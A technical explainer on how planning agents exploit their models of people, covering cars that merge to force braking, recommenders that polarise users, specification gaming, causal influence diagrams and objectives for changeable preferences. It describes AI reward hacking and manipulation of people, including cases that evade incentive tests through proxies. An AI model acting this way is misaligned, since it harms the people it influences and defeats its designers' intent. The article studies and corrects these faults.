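# How to correct a planning agent's reward so that it does not exploit its model of people

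## How planning around people produces strategies nobody intended

A planning agent predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. Engineers build a planner into some systems, such as self-driving cars. Other systems, such as a chatbot trained on users' ratings, may come to act as if they had one. A system like this that works among people needs a *human model*, which predicts how a person will act, judge or change in response to what the agent does. Designers may write that model by hand or learn it from data, and in training they may use a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person.

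A good model of people makes a planning agent more useful, but it also lets the agent find strategies that score well by pressuring, misleading or changing people. The agent may choose one of these even though nobody asked for it. For example, a self-driving car can reach its exit sooner if it makes another driver brake. This often happens because the *written reward*, the reward function the designer supplies, seldom captures everything the designer wants. Researchers in robotics, recommender systems and language-model training have proposed ways to change that reward, or the objective built from it, so that such strategies no longer score well. Autonomous driving illustrates the mechanism well because researchers there expressed all of it, including the model of the person, in a few equations.

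### States, actions and reward

A *state* describes everything that affects what happens next. In driving, it includes the position, heading and speed of each car, and the lane boundaries. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, here a steering angle and an acceleration. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, for example high for good progress and very low for a near-collision. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the steps being considered. Planning means searching for the actions with the highest expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

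An autonomous car cannot compute the best action for every possible traffic situation in advance. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that share space with people, Sadigh (2017) therefore uses a standard shortcut called model predictive control. The car computes the best sequence of actions for the next few steps, carries out only the first, observes the new state and computes again.

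Most autonomous cars of that period treated other drivers as moving obstacles. The software predicted where each car would go and planned a path that stayed out of the way. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) describes the result as overly conservative. The cars never get to merge on a highway, or they get stuck at a four-way stop. The software didn't account for how drivers respond to the car, such as by slowing down when it starts to merge in front of them.

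### The nested problem

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the human driver takes the car's plan as given and does whatever is best in response. The car chooses first and takes that response into account. The paper uses this simpler model instead of treating the two drivers as players in a game, each trying to anticipate and influence the other, for reasons Dragan gives: the computation is intractable, such a game can have many equilibria with no way to tell which one the person is playing, and people do not make everyday decisions this way.

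Write $x_0$ for the present state, $\mathbf{u}_A$ for the agent's sequence of actions over the next $N$ steps, and $\mathbf{u}_H$ for the human driver's. The agent's return is

$$R_A(x_0,\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H)=\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_A(x_t,u_{A,t},u_{H,t}),$$

where $r_A$ is its reward at a single step, $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $u_{A,t}$ and $u_{H,t}$ are the two actions at that step. The driver's return $R_H$ has the same form, with the driver's own reward $r_H$. For any plan $\mathbf{u}_A$, the human model predicts the response

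$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x_0,\mathbf{u}_A)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x_0,\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H),$$

in which "arg max" means the choice that makes the expression largest. The agent then solves

$$\mathbf{u}_A^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_A} R_A\big(x_0,\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H^*(x_0,\mathbf{u}_A)\big).$$

The driver's optimisation problem is nested inside the agent's. The calculation doesn't average over possible outcomes because the researchers assumed that, over a few seconds, the agent's and driver's actions fully determine what happens.

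A toy case with invented numbers shows the effect of the nesting. The agent is in the lane next to a driver and can wait or merge in front. The driver can hold speed or brake.

| Agent | Driver | Driver's return | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | holds speed | 10 | 4 |
| waits | brakes | 6 | 4 |
| merges | holds speed | −50 | −50 |
| merges | brakes | 5 | 9 |

The driver does best by holding speed if the agent waits and by braking if the agent merges. A nested planner predicts this, so it compares a reward of 4 for waiting with 9 for merging, and merges. An agent that treats the driver as a moving obstacle expects a constant speed in both cases, so it compares 4 with −50 and keeps waiting. Merging lowers the driver's reward from 10 to 5, but the agent's reward does not include that loss.

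In the real problem the actions are continuous, and the planner improves its plan by following the slope of its return:

$$\frac{dR_A}{d\mathbf{u}_A}=\frac{\partial R_A}{\partial \mathbf{u}_A}+\frac{\partial R_A}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_A}.$$

The first term on the right is what the agent gains directly by changing its own path. The product after it is what the agent gains because the driver reacts: how much the driver's actions matter to the agent, times how far the agent can shift them. All the influence on the person enters through that product. Sadigh computes its last factor from the driver's reward. At the driver's best response, a small change in the driver's own actions brings no further gain, so the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $\mathbf{u}_H$ is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\mathbf{u}_A$ gives

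$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_A}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_A}.$$

Anyone who has a smooth model of what a driver wants can derive a formula for influencing what the driver does with almost no extra computation.

### Where the driver's reward came from

The driver's reward has to come from data. The researchers used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They assumed that $r_H$ is a weighted sum of features, $r_H = w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights. The features covered distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, closeness to the speed limit, heading along the road, and collision avoidance. They modelled collision avoidance as a bell-shaped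 zone around the other car, stretched along that car's direction of travel.

People do not drive perfectly, so the model's driver is only noisily optimal. The probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to $\exp(R_H)$, so better sequences are more likely but worse ones are still possible. The researchers then picked the weights that made the recorded driving most probable. They had recorded a single person in a simulator, driving among autonomous cars that followed fixed routes.

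That is a thin basis for a theory of drivers, and fits of this type can have errors that are hard to spot. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) compared human drivers with agents whose rewards were learned from those drivers' demonstrations. In one comparison, the people kept a mean time gap of 1.05 seconds and the model 0.85. Some agents collided, and many of these had learned from a demonstration in which the driver moved into the zone covered by the collision feature. The zone's size was fixed, so the fit could match the manoeuvre only by giving collisions a low weight.

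### What the car did

Nobody programmed the car's manoeuvres as signals; they follow from the reward learned for the driver. Merging just ahead puts the driver inside the stretched collision zone. Holding speed would then greatly reduce the driver's reward, while braking would reduce it only a little through the speed feature, so the model predicts braking. When the car sits across two lanes, the remaining lane becomes the driver's best way past. At a four-way stop, the car backs up slightly, which makes it safer for the other driver to go, and the driver goes.

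In three test scenarios, the designers gave the car an ordinary reward for speed and safety, then added a term for an effect on the driver. To slow the driver down, they subtracted the square of the driver's speed. To shift the driver sideways, they rewarded the driver's position to the left or to the right. In the intersection scenario, the added term favoured the driver crossing first. The designers intended these effects, and only the car's way of producing them was a surprise. But when Sadigh and colleagues had the car reach its own goal as fast as possible, it again merged in front of the driver. In that version, slowing the driver was an unintended by-product of the car pursuing its own reward.

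Sadigh's dissertation reports how real people responded. Ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, drove the human car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers compared the ordinary reward with the version that included the added term:

- In the merging scenario, the drivers' squared speed was significantly lower when the car planned to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001; a large F means that the gap between conditions far exceeds the scatter within them).
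- In the lane scenario, the car's reward had a significant effect on where people drove (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). They went further left than in the ordinary condition when the reward favoured left (p < 0.0001) and further right when it favoured right (p < 0.001).
- At the intersection, significantly more drivers crossed first when the car planned for it (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

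The drivers moved the way the model predicted, though not as far as a simulated driver who matched the model exactly. This is a strong result for a human model fitted to one person, and it suggests that an agent can push people in a chosen direction without an accurate picture of them. Sadigh acknowledges that the evidence is limited to a simple simulator, a short planning horizon and one human driver at a time. The three outcomes, speed, lane position and order of crossing, also measure only whether the driver did what the agent's reward called for, and not any harm or inconvenience to the driver.

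### Coordination, and when it becomes a fault

The researchers presented all this as useful coordination. They objected to defensive, opaque cars and offered planning of this kind as a route to "more efficient and communicative behaviors". Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes of influencing drivers positively and calls the resulting manoeuvres more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. This view has considerable merit. Human drivers nudge into gaps all the time, and a car that backs up to let someone through influences that person without harm.

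The 2018 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, went further by having the car probe the driver. Drivers differ in style and attention, so the car estimates how likely it is to be facing each kind of driver and acts to make those estimates more certain. It runs small experiments on the driver, such as inching forward at an intersection or edging into the next lane, and watches the reaction. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues gives the reward for this as the expected drop in uncertainty about the driver plus a weighted term for the car's own goal. The researchers found that probing identified drivers' characteristics significantly better than passive observation did, and they counted probing, too, as coordination.

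Other planners in the same tradition influence the other driver more strongly. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that tailgates the driver ahead and overtakes once the driver changes lane. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories* (2025) models a driver who may switch between leading and following depending on how the autonomous car behaves, and plans the car's path to bring about the switch. The paper reports that, at a simulated intersection, this influences the driver's intention without compromising safety.

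By 2018 some of the same researchers, including Dragan, had noticed that cars which plan around people's reactions "cut people off, or inch forward at intersections to go first" (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, *Courteous Autonomous Cars*). In their simulations, a car with a purely selfish reward turns left across an oncoming driver and forces the driver to brake. In another run it speeds up and squeezes into a small gap. The planner is working correctly in both. Sun and colleagues say that as optimisation and models of people improve, it matters more that the cost function captures what the designers want. To address the problem, they added a courtesy term that penalises the car for the inconvenience it causes.

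The same planning process makes the car back up for a waiting driver and cut another driver off. Whether the result is a courtesy or an imposition depends on the reward, and under a reward that leaves out what the person loses, the two count the same.

### Specification gaming and the human model

When a planning agent exploits its model of people, it is engaging in a form of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". For example, a student rewarded for good homework can copy a classmate's answers and learn nothing. In the computer game Coast Runners, researchers wanted an agent to finish a boat race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent went round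 in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

Whether a surprising strategy is gaming or ingenuity depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and admit that there is no objective way to divide it. They put a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human expert had expected, at the good end. A merge that makes someone brake could fall almost anywhere on the spectrum. It is a success if the designer wanted a car that is assertive in traffic, but it is gaming if the designer also cared about the other driver and left that out of the reward.

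*Exploiting the human model* is specification gaming in which the gain comes from a person's predicted reaction. It differs from an ordinary loophole because more accurate modelling can make it worse. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The trick relied on a bug in the simulated physics, so a more accurate simulator would remove it. But when a car cuts in front of a driver because it predicts the driver will brake, the prediction is correct, and the better the car predicts the braking, the more tightly it can cut in. The designer cannot simply delete the human model, because the car uses the same predictions to avoid hitting anyone.

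Some cases involve no explicit model of a person. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Training had rewarded whatever the evaluators approved, which was enough to fit the hand's behaviour to their mistakes.

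The fault has three sources, and one system can have more than one of them. The reward may omit negative effects on the person, as when a car is rewarded for the time it gains by merging but not penalized for making another driver brake. The reward may depend on something about the person that the agent can change, as when a navigation system scored on user satisfaction nudges users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Or the human model may be wrong, so that the agent relies on a reaction that doesn't happen, such as a distracted driver braking in time.

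## Finding which part of the objective pays for the behaviour

The right correction depends on whether the reward lacks a penalty, the agent can raise its reward by changing someone, or its human model is wrong. A correction for the wrong fault can leave the behaviour in place. For example, if a car wrongly predicts that a distracted driver will brake, a penalty for delaying that driver does not correct the prediction. Before changing anything, a designer can diagram how the agent's actions affect its reward, measure how much of the reward comes through the agent's effect on the person, and compare the findings with the symptoms of each fault.

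### Drawing the diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of a decision problem. Squares mark decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action. Circles mark chance nodes, for facts about the world such as a user's opinions. Diamonds mark utility nodes, whose total the agent maximises. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows that value when it chooses, and any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. No chain of arrows may lead back to its own start. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a short introduction to the method.

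Arrows are claims about cause, which are stronger than claims about correlation. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference. Seeing that a sprinkler has run for ten minutes is evidence about the time of year, but turning it on yourself is not. Similarly, seeing many political posts may be correlated with holding strong opinions only because the recommender shows those posts to people whose opinions were already strong. An arrow from posts to opinions means that different posts would have led to different opinions.

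Analysts traditionally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to predict what a trained system will do. Its central concept for this is the *control incentive*, which was introduced in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020). An agent has a control incentive on a variable when it could gain reward through its effect on that variable.

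Write $U$ for the agent's total reward, $o$ for what it observes before choosing, and $\pi^*$ for a policy that earns the most reward. Let $X_d$ be the value that a variable $X$ would have had if the agent had taken some other action $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when the agent acts as it actually does but $X$ takes that other value. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some $d$ gives

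$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

Checking this directly requires numerical values for every link, but the graphical criterion requires only the arrows. A diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point the same way) runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

If there is no such path, either the action cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the reward, so resetting $X$ to the value it would have had under a different action changes nothing. The other half of the proof uses an example with a path. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the reward is the last variable's value. The best choice is 1. Resetting $X$ to the value it would have had under 0 cuts the reward from 1 to 0, so there is a control incentive. A path therefore makes an incentive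 possible, but whether a particular system has one depends on its numerical values.

Both papers apply the criterion to a recommender that chooses posts and earns reward for clicks. Its diagram contains two routes from the decision to the reward:

$$\text{posts}\to\text{clicks},\qquad \text{posts}\to\text{influenced opinions}\to\text{clicks}.$$

The influenced opinions lie on a path from the posts to the reward, so the recommender may have a control incentive over them. Carey and colleagues suggest that posts that provoke strong emotions could raise the click rate, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the posts. The recommender would gain from changing these opinions but can't, so the criterion rules out a control incentive over them.

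The direct arrow from posts to clicks should stay, because it represents the reward for showing people what they already like. Carey and colleagues see little hope of cutting the second arrow, from posts to opinions. The designer should instead remove the third, from influenced opinions to the reward, since the designer decides what the system is rewarded for. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Path-specific objectives, a family of corrections described later, generalise this idea.

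### A variable that the software does not store

A diagram can easily leave out variables that are not in the software, such as users' opinions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows this problem in recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from reward by trial and error. These recommenders typically use a record of recent clicks as their state. A diagram of that state has nodes for recommendations, click records and rewards but none for opinions, so every path in it looks harmless.

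In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Something outside the click record must therefore affect clicks, and reading articles may change it. Once the diagram includes this hidden variable, it shows a path from a recommendation, through the user's later opinions, to later clicks.

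Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender to see whether it would use such a path. It recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They assumed that articles from the opposing side raised a user's chance of clicking on articles from the user's own side, up to a limit of 0.75.

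With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles. They seldom clicked on these, but seeing them raised the reward from left-wing articles shown later. The researchers found the recommender exploiting every type of user except the centrist. They had built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such effects are on real platforms. It shows that a standard learning algorithm can find and use such an effect where one exists, even if doing so lowers the reward early on.

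### Measuring the incentive

To find out how much an agent earns through a person, hold the human variable at the value it would have had under another action and recompute the return. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and the alternative is $b$. Write $X_a$ and $X_b$ for the person's opinion, or another human variable, after each action, and $R(a,X_a)$ for the return. The advantage of $a$ over $b$ then splits into two parts:

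$$R(a,X_a)-R(b,X_b)=\underbrace{R(a,X_a)-R(a,X_b)}_{\text{earned through the person}}+\underbrace{R(a,X_b)-R(b,X_b)}_{\text{earned in other ways}}.$$

A reader's comment on *counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman, supplies a good case with invented numbers. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user reaches each one by clicking a link or else leaves the site. The user clicks on a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. For a panda post the probability is 0.4, but reading one makes the user so keen on pandas that they click on every panda post after it. The expected numbers of clicks follow from these probabilities:

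| Posts | User's opinion of pandas | Calculation | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| five about cats | original | 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ | 0.97 |
| five about pandas | changes after the first post | 0.4 × 5 | 2.00 |
| five about pandas | fixed at its original value | 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ | 0.66 |

Panda posts get 1.03 more clicks than cat posts. The change of opinion adds 2.00 − 0.66 = 1.34 clicks, and the rest of the difference is 0.66 − 0.97 = −0.31, so panda posts would be the worse choice without the change of opinion.

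The definition of a control incentive keeps the agent's best action fixed and changes only the person. If the designer instead kept the cat posts and gave the user the new enthusiasm for pandas, the test would miss the incentive. Expected clicks would remain at 0.97, because liking pandas has no effect on clicks on cat posts.

The same calculation works for the invented merging example in the previous section. Merging gives the car a reward of 9 because the driver brakes, and waiting gives it 4. If the driver held speed, as they would if the car waited, merging would give −50. The driver's reaction therefore contributes 59 to merging's advantage over waiting, and the other part is −54. A large contribution from the driver's reaction doesn't prove a fault, because almost any merge in heavy traffic depends on somebody making room.

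*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a similar comparison to define one kind of intent. Roughly, an agent intends its influence on a variable if, without that influence, its chosen action would do no better than the alternative. The panda posts meet this condition, since 0.66 is less than 0.97. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a related definition that researchers can test on the behaviour of agents, including language-model agents. The test is whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Both definitions have the same path criterion as a control incentive.

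Splitting an effect in this way is called mediation analysis, and it is also used outside AI safety. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) considers medical treatments that work partly through an adverse reaction such as fever, and aims to find the treatment with the largest effect apart from that reaction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that splits the long-run effect of a sequence of actions into direct and mediated parts.

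In practice, nobody can observe a user who has read the panda posts without being changed by them, so the designer needs a simulator or a human model that lets them set the opinion by hand. The answer is only as accurate as that model. Carey points out that experiments cannot reveal such a quantity without further assumptions.

Another way to check is to retrain the agent. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the policy an agent learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' preferences, and they count any difference as exploitation of the user. This requires a simulation in which the designer can turn that effect off, but it does not require splitting the reward into parts.

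If a language-model agent is too expensive to retrain, a designer can vary the situation instead. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) includes two versions of a task. The agent may take a certain action in both, but the action helps with the task in only one. If the agent takes the action more often when it helps, the action's usefulness is affecting the agent's behaviour. A designer could test for persuasion in the same way, using two conversations in which changing the user's mind helps the agent with its task in only one.

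### Matching the symptoms to the fault

The table sets out what to look for in each case.

| Fault | Symptom | Test | Kind of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward omits a loss to the person | The agent gains while the person loses time, comfort or safety | Compare the person's own return under the agent's action and under the alternative, and check whether the written reward registers the loss | Add the person's interests to the reward |
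| The reward depends on something about the person that the agent can change | Opinions, tastes or ratings move towards whatever scores well, sometimes after a period in which the agent accepts low reward | Look for a path through that variable, then hold it fixed and recompute the return | Penalise the change, remove the reward that flows through the person, or shorten the optimisation horizon |
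| The human model is wrong | The agent earns less with real people than it predicted | Compare predicted reactions with observed ones, and score the same plan under a different human model | Improve the model, or choose plans that still work when it is wrong |

Checking the human model first makes sense because the hold-fixed test usually relies on its predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a driver will brake, the test will show the car gaining a large reward from the driver's reaction, but the car will never receive that reward on the road.

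An omitted loss can be harder to tell apart from a reward that depends on a changeable person. The merging car and the panda recommender both earn reward through somebody's reaction, so the hold-fixed test gives a large figure for both. They differ in whether the designer can say what would be better for the person. A designer can fairly easily put a number on a driver's lost time, but few would want to specify which political opinions a user ought to hold. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable like the user's opinions a *delicate state*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They recommend removing the agent's incentive to control such a state instead of trying to reward the right value.

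### Where the diagnosis can fail

Whether the criterion finds an incentive can depend on how the diagram is drawn, even when no variable is missing. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the path to it passes through the future state of the world, which meets the criterion for a possible control incentive. If the utility node is the estimate, the future state is no longer on the path, so the criterion is not met. The program is the same in both cases and can be just as finely tuned to influence the future. A designer worried about influence should therefore use the actual reward as the utility node.

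Language models can now help draw causal influence diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), an agent builds a diagram of its task, consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. This saves work, though an agent can overlook a hidden variable as easily as a person can.

Everitt and colleagues proved the criterion for a single decision, but most planning agents make many, and whether there is an incentive at one decision can depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. An agent that has entered 9 has an incentive to control the second digit, but an agent that has entered 8 does not, because no second digit will open the lock. Carey proves that the criterion can still rule incentives out: if a designer treats every decision except one as a chance node and finds no path, there is no control incentive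 at that decision, whatever the agent does elsewhere. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method that limits how far ahead an agent is optimised, similarly analyses its agent one action at a time.

The most serious objection is that an agent can influence someone without any control incentive. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that matches a new player against a skilled opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys it. Suppose a sword and a mace are equally useful, but the mace costs more. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designer has the system predict purchases from each player's original opinion of the weapons.

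A match against the mace changes that opinion, but it also teaches the player how to use a mace. These two changes always occur together in the data, so the system may attribute the purchase to the new skill. If it does, it will still choose the opponent with the mace when the opinion is held fixed. The hold-fixed test would fail for the same reason, unless the designer held both the opinion and the skill fixed. Carey and colleagues warned that the absence of an incentive means little if another variable can act as a proxy.

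In a reply to the post, the researchers behind the criterion agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive over it. They had renamed the concept an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish controlling a variable as a means to reward from controlling it as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem went further, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

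Side effects can also occur without a proxy. When Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw, preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. To cover such cases, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would leave it. The graphical criterion for this incentive is broader because the decision must affect both the variable and the reward, but the variable need not affect the reward. By this criterion, users' opinions remain a concern even after the designer stops rewarding the recommender for changing them, and someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable.

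## Deciding which influence on people is acceptable

To limit an agent's influence on people, a designer has to say which influence is unacceptable. Asking whether the people themselves approve is not a reliable test, because the agent may change what they approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against something Alice wanted at one of those times.

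The problem is harder if the assistant caused the change. Suppose it was trained with a reward for Alice's future satisfaction. It may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet and the assistant, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made her first request.

### A reward function that can change

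The usual model of a planning problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person would judge the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next cognitive state, so one action can change both. Here, a *self* means the person in a particular cognitive state.

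Each self can also score actions the agent takes while the person is in another cognitive state. For example, a sober person may have firm views about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk. The designer therefore has to choose which self's score counts at each step. Making the cognitive state part of the ordinary state would not settle that choice. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best by every self's standard.

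Their definition of influence needs a baseline, for which they use an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$ for the person's sequence of cognitive states over $H$ steps. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The influence can be a side effect, as in Carey's definition of an impact incentive. Beneficial influence also counts, such as teaching a child to read.

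Inaction can be hard to define for a particular system. A recommender, for instance, has to show something. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In their main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two selves score the agent's actions as follows:

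| | Agent does nothing | Agent shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, whereas Influenced Bob always wants to see it.

Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. Bob starts in his natural state, so doing nothing for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Showing the content at every step earns −100 for the first exposure and +100 for each later one, or $-100+100(H-1)$ in total.

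| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the agent earns more by changing Bob. It loses 100 points once for his original objection, then collects the scores of someone who no longer objects. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly optimise something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. They also prove a theorem, described later, about how a longer optimisation horizon can make influence worthwhile.

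Adding the scores of different selves assumes that a point is worth the same to each of them. A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, but the argument needs this assumption. Natural Bob could report a larger loss to cancel the later gains, and influenced Bob could respond by reporting larger gains, with no natural place to stop.

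A second example makes the assumption look worse. The person's initial self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The agent therefore acts against the wishes of both selves, because the influenced self gives both actions higher scores. This hardly counts as doing what the person wants, though someone who thinks a good life consists of as much satisfaction as possible might accept it.

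### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is the score that self $\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $\theta_0$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_H$ are the person's selves at the start, at step $t$ and at the end. Under each objective, the agent maximises the expected value of the corresponding formula.

| Objective | Formula or rule | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
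|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The self at each step | The agent gains by turning the person into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | The self at the end | The agent can change the person first and collect approval for everything afterwards |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | The self at the start | The agent may hold the person to old preferences, or change them and leave them unhappy |
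| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_\theta(t)$ | The selves the person would have had under inaction | The agent may still change the person, and gets no credit for helping them develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that do not influence the person | The self at each step | It rules out welcome influence and often leaves only inaction |
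| Myopic reward | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the present step only | The present self | Influence that pays immediately still pays, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One self, $\theta^*$, picked by the designer | The designer has to know which self is right, and the agent may still move the person away from it |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Choose an efficient policy among those that every self rates at least as highly as inaction | Every self the person could become | Often only inaction qualifies |

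Final reward is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it gives the agent an even stronger reason to change Bob than real-time reward does. When the agent plans only one step ahead, showing the content produces influenced Bob, who scores it at +100. Doing nothing leaves natural Bob, who scores doing nothing at +10. The agent therefore changes him, whereas under real-time reward it would leave him alone when planning one step ahead.

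Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training of language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then score well because it flatters the rater or leaves out inconvenient information. If the whole answer counts as a single action, the same training looks more like myopic reward. These comparisons rest on idealised assumptions, including that the system can work out a person's cognitive state from what it observes.

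Natural shifts reward uses the preferences a person would have had without the agent, so it doesn't rely on preferences the agent has created. This gives the sensible answer for Bob, because without the agent he would have stayed in his natural state and kept objecting. Initial reward gives the same answer more simply. Carroll had earlier used natural preference shifts in a penalty for recommenders, which a later section describes.

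### Holding the agent to the first preference

Initial reward looks safe because changing Bob does not change the scores the agent receives. The agent is always given natural Bob's scores, so it loses 100 points for each exposure, however much Bob might later enjoy it. The previous section's proposed correction for recommenders, which rewards the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions, is based on similar reasoning.

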